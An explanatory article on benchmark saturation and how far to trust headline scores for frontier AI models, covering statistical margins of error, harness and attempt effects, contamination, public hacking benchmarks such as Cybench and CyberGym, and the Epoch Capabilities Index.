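# Benchmark saturation and how far to trust headline scores for frontier AI models

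## What a benchmark score is and when a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, visual puzzles or staged break-ins to computer systems. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Interest centres on frontier models, the most capable at a given date. When a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it publishes a list of benchmark results. The headline score is the single number the developer announces for each result.

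OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 3 September 2026 announcement of its then flagship model, gives three headline scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (hacking). OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates" all three benchmarks. Following the mathematics score from the tasks to the announcement helps show what goes into such a score.

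### From the tasks to the launch table

FrontierMath is a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Tier 4 has had 43 problems since a correction in June 2026. Epoch does not publish them, because a model trained on a problem may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test tasks or answers that appear in training data. Keeping the problems unpublished gives incomplete protection, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to some of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers tests on an earlier version, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, solved eight problems at least once, including five of those 20. If the eight were spread at random across all 48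 problems, three or four would be expected among the 20, so this small sample shows no sign that access helped.

To take a test, a language model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Epoch's runs, the models could search the web and execute code. The harness usually also enforces a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write on a task before the attempt ends. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on launch day by the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, shows how much the harness can affect a score. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the same test in a second harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI, and OpenAI's announcement led with that score.

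A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets, because its output varies from one run to the next. Testers therefore distinguish pass@1, the share of tasks solved on one attempt, from pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems (13%) in the ChatGPT web app and six in Epoch AI's own harness. The two runs solved eight different problems between them, so Epoch AI gave the model's pass@2 as 17%. That total is closer to the six expected if the model could either always or never solve a given problem than to the roughly eleven expected if every problem had the same 13% chance of being solved on each run.

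If a model has chance p of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p at one half and four attempts, these are 94% and 6%. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Humanity’s First Exam*, using 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on a pass@4 measure over families of related prompts. When every attempt in a family had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%. That figure is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the prompts were built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Which measure to use depends on the application, since an attacker who can retry unnoticed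 needs only one success, while a firm that automates its invoices needs every attempt to succeed.

Grading is simplest when an answer is either right or wrong. Other tests need judgement, and their scoring rules differ in ways their percentages don't show. Artificial Analysis uses human graders for AA-3D, a test of interactive 3D scenes (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, has a partial-credit measure. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives a submission with an invented citation zero on its main measure, however good the rest is. ARC Prize marks tasks that a model did not finish as incorrect (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

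The average of the grader's marks then appears in a launch table. OpenAI's table for Tier 4, reprinted by the software company Vellum, lists 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score is about 42 of the 43 problems, and OpenAI rounded it up to 98% in the headline.

Two scores side by side in such a table may come from rather different tests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) examined the 5.5-point lead that OpenAI claimed over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam in November 2026. OpenAI had set the two models to different levels of reasoning effort. Its own model's score covered 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. The developer also decides which results to include. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the same launch, *Astra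 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls OpenAI's graphs "as always somewhat selected". Results are usually mixed enough to allow such selection. Among the scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark by 69.9% to 61.2% but loses to it on a business one by 51.4% to 53.9%.

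### Hacking tests

Tests of software security go through the same steps. A common form is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a hacking puzzle in which the designer hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness. A model solves the task by recovering the string, so grading takes almost no judgment. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps on a simulated computer network.

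Vulnerability discovery, which means finding a security weakness in software, is easy to confuse with exploit development, which means building an input that turns a known weakness into unauthorised behaviour. Suppose a web browser copies an image's caption into memory without checking its length. Someone who notices the missing check has discovered a vulnerability. To exploit it, someone must still create an image file whose overlong caption makes the browser run the attacker's code, and modern browsers have several defences against that. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. This is a result about discovery and doesn't show how many of those flaws the model could have exploited.

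Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Even if a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles is a valid test of solving such puzzles, it may be a poor test of the ability to break into a company's network.

### The margin of error

Even a valid test with a fair harness gives a score that is partly luck, since another selection of similar tasks would have produced a somewhat different number. Suppose a model solves tasks of a certain kind with probability s. Each task then contributes a variance of s(1 − s), and the average over n independent tasks has a variance of s(1 − s)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score on this test and the score on an endless supply of such tasks:

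SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A score of 90% on 40 tasks has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or about 4.7 percentage points. On 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The usual 95% range, roughly two standard errors either side of the score, is 81% to 99% for 40 tasks and 87% to 93% for 500. To halve the standard error, a tester needs four times as many tasks.

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is 2.3 points for Astra's 97.6% and 5.0 points for Fable 5.1's 87.8%, so the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 10.8 points. Astra's 9.8-point lead in the launch table looks large but falls just short of that threshold.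 Opus 5, more than 24 points behind Astra, is clearly weaker on this kind of problem.

This calculation is rough because it ignores that both models faced the same problems, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. The formula also fails at the ends of the scale, where it gives a score of 100% a standard error of zero. It leaves out any error that more tasks of the same kind would not reduce, such as contamination, a favourable harness or a wrong answer key.

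### Saturation, stagnation and human level

When OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" a benchmark, it meant that one model had come close to full marks. Researchers need a definition that covers the leading models together, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling is the highest score possible in practice, which can be below 100% if some tasks are flawed.

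To check the first condition, they subtract the fifth-best model's score from the best model's and ask whether the gap is within 1.96 standard errors of the difference. They calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items do not end up with tiny errors. A test of 500 tasks counts as if it had 22, and the standard error of a 90% score grows from 1.3 points to 6.3. This generous allowance for noise means that more benchmarks will meet the condition than under the plain formula.

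The second condition is harder to check because nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in. The index behind their count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 therefore measures only crowding, and some of the 29 may be cases of what they call stagnation.

A benchmark has stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. The models may share a limitation, or the test may be too noisy or too coarse to separate them. The difference from saturation matters because stagnation can end abruptly. In slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle sets, where models bunched together at low scores until new methods arrived. The paper, which drew its benchmarks from developers' reports up to November 2025, names ARC-AGI among the tests that had resisted saturation.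 A year later, that is no longer true of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* has five entries from three developers, dated between 13 October and 17 November 2026, all with exactly 98.5% on that set.

A model can reach human level on a benchmark before the benchmark is saturated. In 2023 the best model on the Visual Question Answering Challenge, a test with open-ended questions about images, scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). That left more than 15 points above it, enough room for later models to differ measurably. Human baselines are also hard to use as a threshold for saturation because testers measure them inconsistently or not at all.

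### How long benchmarks last

Saturation is not new. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had risen by 0.1 points in a year, from 91%. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to virology, took nearly four years to go from a best score of 43.9% to many models scoring about 88%, and its successors have saturated faster.

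| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | Later top score | Changes to the task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | about 88% (mid-2024) | Harder successors such as MMLU-Pro |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 64.7% with tools (April 2026); 80.2% on HLE-Diamond (November 2026) | 3,000 questions, then 2,500; HLE-Diamond has 1,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | 95.8% (November 2026) | Separate successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026 |
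| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 50 problems, then a corrected set of 43 |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was a direct response to MMLU. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, and the launch paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, says the exam was intended to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version that the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in Nature a year later, in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, still explains that the exam was built because models had passed 90% on MMLU. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* had moved the original exam to its "legacy" list, next to MMLU-Pro, and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions.

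The two HLE figures in the table are therefore results on different exams, and even scores on the original are hard to compare. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people mix results on the full set with results on the text-only part, where scores tend to be higher. Search engines have also indexed copies of the questions, so a model with web access may find them.

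HLE-Diamond is not yet saturated. Fable 5.2 leads with 80.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra follows with 72.2%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that 8-point difference is about 1.9 points, so the test easily separates the two models.

ARC-AGI-2 is closer to saturation. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. By 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%), Fable 5.2 (93.8%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (92.5%). If the test has about 120 tasks, the number in ARC Prize's public contest, the standard error of the difference between the highest and lowest of these four scores is 3.0 points. The actual difference is 3.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster. No frontier model reached 1% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026, and ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, though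 the choice of harness accounts for some of that increase.

Part of the rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from repairs to the test. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed twelve across all of FrontierMath's tiers, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy. Scores rose across the board, while the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The 5% of July 2025 and the 97.6% of September 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, although a faulty answer key can hardly explain most of the gap.

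Some tests are now close to needing replacement before they are finished. Artificial Analysis's robotics benchmark is still a research preview, at version 0.1. In November 2026 the top three models scored 79, 78 and 75 on it, and the company was already adding harder tasks.

Researchers can agree that Astra solved about 42 of 43 problems and still disagree about what else a reader may infer from that score. Some say that any one benchmark may be flawed or saturated, but that many benchmarks taken together track real progress. Others hold that a score is evidence of little beyond performance on the test itself. Still others argue that published scores are too low, because testers give models too few attempts, too small a token budget or too simple a harness. People who argue this often prefer to measure a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human,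 that a model completes at a stated success rate.

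## How models came to solve the public hacking benchmarks

Hacking benchmarks are a good test of these views. In 2023, a leading model failed most tasks written for high-school students, and by April 2026 another had scored full marks on tasks from professional competitions. Academics, developers and a government institute published scores over that period, in enough detail to separate some of the models' improvement from changes in the tests.

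### Student competitions

InterCode-CTF came out in August 2023 with 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. It uses the framework from *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which lets a model run a command, see the output and correct its mistakes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 40 of the 100 tasks.

Sixteen months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported solving 95% of the tasks (81 of 85) and declared the benchmark saturated. Much of the gain came from the harness and from repeated attempts. In a setup close to the original, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in one attempt and 43 within ten. The researchers then raised the limit on actions from 10 to 30, let the model see everything it had done so far, installed the tools it had tried to use and had it write its reasoning before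 each action. With these changes and five attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks. The total rose to 81 when o1-preview, a more powerful OpenAI model, did the planning.

The 95% is not quite comparable with earlier results, because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks, most of which needed unavailable internet resources. EnIGMA, a more elaborate harness, had solved 72 of the 100 three months earlier. If those 72 were all among the remaining 85 tasks, EnIGMA would have scored 85% on the smaller set.

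There were also signs of contamination. When stuck, an agent sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different task. Turtayev and colleagues therefore told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. They thought seven of these tasks were easy but suspected that the training data contained part of the benchmark. Excluding all nine tasks would still leave a score of at least 72 out of 76, or 95%. This is only partly reassuring, since a model may remember how to solve a task without being able to recite its flag.

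*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) raised the difficulty to university level, with 200 tasks from New York University's annual competition. GPT-4 solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in every category, even though a task counted as solved if one of five attempts succeeded. Its category scores add up to 10 of the 200 tasks. Mixtral and LLaMA, which anyone can download, solved none.

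Claude 3, an Anthropic model, scored 1,500 points on the tasks of the 2022 final, above the human teams' median of 1,321, but zero on those of the 2023 final. It may have remembered the 2022 tasks from its training data, whereas the 2023 tasks were newer than that data, as Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) noted in *Cybench*. The difference could also be luck, since the hardest tasks were worth 500 points each and solving three of them would have been enough for 1,500.

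### Cybench

Zhang and colleagues intended their benchmark, Cybench, to remain relevant "for years to come". Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and a miscellaneous category.

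In one HKCert task, the model receives the source code of a website with a login page that asks for one-time codes. This code contains a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a running server that the model can reach only over the network. A program compares the model's answer with the real flag and awards 1 or 0, without checking how the model obtained it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution script for every task, so a score of 100% should be possible.

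The organisers of the New York competition had rated difficulty by their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues instead used the time the first human team took to solve each task in the actual competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, whereas the InterCode-CTF tasks took that benchmark's creators 3.5 minutes on average. Most professionals working alone would need longer than the first solve time, because it comes from the fastest team in a field of specialists.

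When the benchmark launched in August 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the eight models tested, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. GPT-4o came second with 12.5%, though the difference is well within the margin of error for 40 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tried other harnesses and counted the best of three attempts, the top score rose only to 20%. On their own, the models solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Between them, they solved 73% of the tasks that had taken 11 minutes or less.

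Because the models could not solve many of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues also divided each one into subtasks, such as naming the file that contains the weakness, and gave partial credit. Scoring by subtask changed the ranking. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on subtasks, with 46.8% against 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but solved only 10% of the complete tasks when it had to find the steps itself.

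### From 17.5% to 100%

Anthropic reports Cybench results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an average pass@1 of 93%, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and called the benchmark saturated. Two months later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on every attempt, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models.

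Secondary accounts disagree on whether Opus 4.6 reached 100% on one attempt or needed 30, and the cards give some support to both versions. In February, Anthropic reported 93% on one attempt and 100% only when one success in 30 attempts was enough. In April, it explained that some older scores had changed because its grader had marked correct answers as wrong. The new scores for older models appear only as bars in a chart. A set of unofficial notes, also titled *Cybench*, lists the score shown by the Opus 4.6 bar as 1.00. With 30 attempts at each of 35 tasks, a score that rounds to 1.00 means at most five failures in 1,050 attempts. The corrected score for Opus 4.6 on one attempt was therefore also about 100%.

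| Model | February 2026 card (37 tasks) | April 2026 card (35 tasks, regraded) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 100% |

The cards also differ in how many of the 40 tasks Anthropic left out for technical reasons, with three dropped in February and five in April. Dropping two more tasks can account for only part of the change in scores. If Opus 4.5 had always failed both, leaving them out would have raised its score from 79% to about 84%, but the chart shows 89%. The rest must come from the grading errors or from other changes in Anthropic's setup. The correction is larger than many of the leads that developers announce at launch.

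Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in each of Anthropic's ten runs, so luck on individual attempts is not a serious concern. The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. The full set has 40 tasks, and if Mythos Preview had failed the five missing ones, its score would be 87.5%. A model that can never solve 8% of tasks of this kind would still have about a 5% chance of encountering none of them in a random sample of 35.

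Cybench also lost its protection against contamination as its tasks aged. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks so that the models of 2024 would not have seen them. By 2026, a new model's training data could include all 40, along with the detailed solutions that the competitions' organisers had published. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because scores also rose on tests that are harder to memorise, but a Cybench score alone cannot rule out memorisation.

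Anthropic's own challenges lasted only slightly longer. In February, Opus 4.6 still failed two of 18 cryptography tasks and two of seven tasks that involved breaking into vulnerable software on a server, even with 30 attempts at each. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag tests, and it was considering whether to keep reporting such scores.

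Academic summaries fell behind the developers' results. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 4 February 2026) listed the best performance as 55% on Cybench and 22% on NYU CTF Bench. The Cybench figure was five points below the score that Anthropic's card of the same month gave for the older Sonnet 4.5.

### Flaws in real software

CyberGym (2025) uses 1,507 flaws that once existed in real open-source software, unlike staged puzzles, whose weaknesses are planted for players to find. The model receives a description of the flaw and must produce an input that makes the program crash. The attempt counts only if the same input does not crash a repaired version of the program. This task involves less than full vulnerability discovery, because the model already knows roughly what is wrong, and much less than full exploit development, because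 crashing a program does not give an attacker control over it.

Zhuo and colleagues gave 28.9% as the best CyberGym score in February 2026. In April, Anthropic reported 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, each on one attempt per task. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of these scores is only about one percentage point, so the 16-point gap is far too large to be chance. But Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.7 gave Opus 4.6 a higher score of 74%, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence.

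A score of 83% may be close to CyberGym's ceiling. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which would put the ceiling at about 95%. It suspects the ceiling is even lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model has to use the flaw described. Anthropic had reported that frontier models could crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw was allowed. In some of the remaining failures, then, the model may have found a different flaw from the one the task required.

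CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of known security flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, consists of 40 web applications, each with an exploitable flaw. For each application, a model scores 1 if it causes any one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading protected files or gaining unauthorized privileges, and 0 otherwise. The best result that Zhuo and colleagues listed was 12.5%, or five of the 40.

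OpenAI's system cards report CVE-Bench scores, but these are not comparable with the series that begins at 12.5%. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 applications and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. A test of 34 tasks is also too small to reliably separate models with similar scores, since a score of 50% has a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

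Nearly saturated benchmarks had already caused confusion by then. In spring 2026, some observers argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI disagreed, saying that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and that many of the benchmarks were so close to saturation that the stronger model could score only slightly higher. The gap was large on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

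### The AI Security Institute's four tiers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023. It sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Its results are a useful check on developers' own because it has no model to sell. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that outsiders cannot run the Institute's tests. This restriction makes the tasks harder for a model to memorise, but the protection is only partial, because the Institute's evaluation then included tasks from picoCTF and the New York competition.

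The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025, about a year earlier. The expert tier was thus the only part of the suite where the Institute could show that scores were rising quickly and were still well below 100%.

The Institute does not say when models nearly solved the three easiest tiers, and it publishes those scores only as points on charts. It does say that two years before the Mythos Preview evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Models had a budget of up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on the two easiest tiers and up to 50 million on the two hardest. Comparing an apprentice score with an expert score therefore mixes differences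 in task difficulty with differences in token budget. The Institute also runs cyber ranges.

### "Totally saturated"

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published on 7 July 2026, David Slater called public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater co-founded Armadin, which uses AI for red teaming (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses). He said Armadin's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise, and that the company had reached its verdict on them by the last quarter of 2025.

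Slater has a commercial interest in this verdict, because Armadin sells continuous testing of real systems, which is easier to sell if fixed public tests are worthless. Axios gives no scores for his agents. Other models' published results suggest that the claim was premature. Opus 4.5 scored 79% on Cybench before the regrading, and even in 2026 Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym in Anthropic's first count. Slater's agents may have been ahead of these models, since Armadin had trained them for the purpose.

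By mid-2026, his description fit the older tests much better. In June, Epoch AI considered both Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated, but not newer public tests such as ExploitBench. Slater complains more specifically that the public tests measure only the "bare bones fundamentals" of hacking. He wants tests that involve longer attacks in realistic environments and record how much effort or money an attack takes.

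### What developers report instead

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview already gave more weight to real software than to puzzles. Its new test used flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and had to develop an exploit from them, with five attempts per group. It earned half a point for partial control of the program and a full point for complete control. Anthropic removed several of the browser's defences for the test, so a full point does not mean the exploit would have worked against an ordinary user.

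Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but the 250 attempts are less evidence than they seem because almost every successful one relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. Mythos Preview still led when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws to gain complete control, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

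Developers have also turned to longer tasks. CyScenarioBench, from the testing company Irregular, requires a model to complete an entire attack scenario and gives no partial credit. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported scores of 36.7% for the new model, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had scored 0% in their developers' safety reports. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the developers' figures are comparable, which is rare among hacking tests.

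OpenAI's system cards report CVE-Bench alongside a filtered version of NYU CTF Bench, from which OpenAI usually runs only the hardest tasks, and 15 cyber ranges that OpenAI built itself. The scores depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI reports pass@12 for the capture-the-flag tasks, so a model with a one-in-five chance on each independent attempt would score 93%. A cyber range counts as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts.

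## The view that scores taken together track real progress

The short lives of InterCode-CTF and Cybench are typical, since benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. People who trust scores in aggregate accept this, and also that any single score is noisy. They argue that results on many tests rise together, because a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at most others. Researchers can then combine short-lived tests into one long scale, on which the errors of individual tests partly cancel out.

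Epoch AI has taken this idea furthest with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's benchmark results into one number. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. The code is public, so outsiders can check the calculation.

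### One scale for many tests

The method gives each model m a capability C_m. It gives each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes only about 13 points.

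A test whose scores rise steeply with ability separates similar models well, but only for a short time. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a test is precise within a narrow range of ability if its tasks are about equally hard. If the tasks vary widely in difficulty, the test covers a wider range but has few tasks at each level, so its results are noisier.

Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, model B scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and model C scores 73% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units more capable than A, the new benchmark's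 difficulty is one unit above B's capability, and C's capability is one unit above that difficulty. C is therefore four units more capable than A, although no benchmark included both. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the old benchmark and A about 5% on the new one.

With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It does not use release dates or the amount of computing power that training took. The rise in capability over time is therefore a finding rather than an assumption.

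The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On that scale, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

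A straight line fitted to the frontier scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Ho and colleagues also searched the data for a change of pace and found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since April 2024. The same search detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic nonetheless used its own version of the index to evaluate Mythos Preview, according to the unofficial notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

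### Near the ceiling

The logistic curve also explains why saturated tests hide progress. Suppose a new model's capability gain over its predecessor, multiplied by the benchmark's slope, is 0.4. If the older model scored 50%, the new one should score 59.9%, but if the older model scored 98%, the same gain should raise the score only to 98.65%.

Such a small difference is also much harder to distinguish from chance. A test needs about 190 tasks for a rise from 50% to 59.9% to be statistically significant, but about 3,000 for a rise from 98% to 98.65%, which is more than almost any hacking benchmark has.

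A score of 100% is even less informative, because it corresponds to infinite capability in the formula. Epoch AI therefore treats it as 99.9%. It also leaves a model out of the index unless at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. So an index that combines tests still needs unsaturated ones, and it could not rate new models tested only on benchmarks they could nearly solve.

New tests have the opposite problem, because when almost every model scores near 0%, the scores provide little information about how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates improve once some models start to succeed, so a frontier model's position can shift after its release even if nobody retests it.

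### How strongly scores correlate

The index is useful only if one number captures much of the difference between models. Ho and colleagues used R² to check how well it reproduces scores. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. It averaged 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. This is a lenient check, because Ho and colleagues had also used those scores to fit the curves.

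Other researchers did not assume that a single ability lay behind the scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis, which Ho and colleagues cite, used nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. One roughly matches the index, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's Claude models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had reported in 2024 that a handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores.

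The index's errors are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A buyer who needs a model for one of these tasks should look at the relevant benchmark before the index.

Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The index had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Some benchmarks did better, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but on far fewer models. Two predicted less accurately than guessing the average would have.

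This comparison supports aggregation, though less strongly than the figure of 0.85 suggests. The index and METR's data shared only about 26 models, so the prediction was tested on roughly ten. METR's time horizons also come from test tasks, mostly in software, so the comparison shows agreement between tests but not with practical work.

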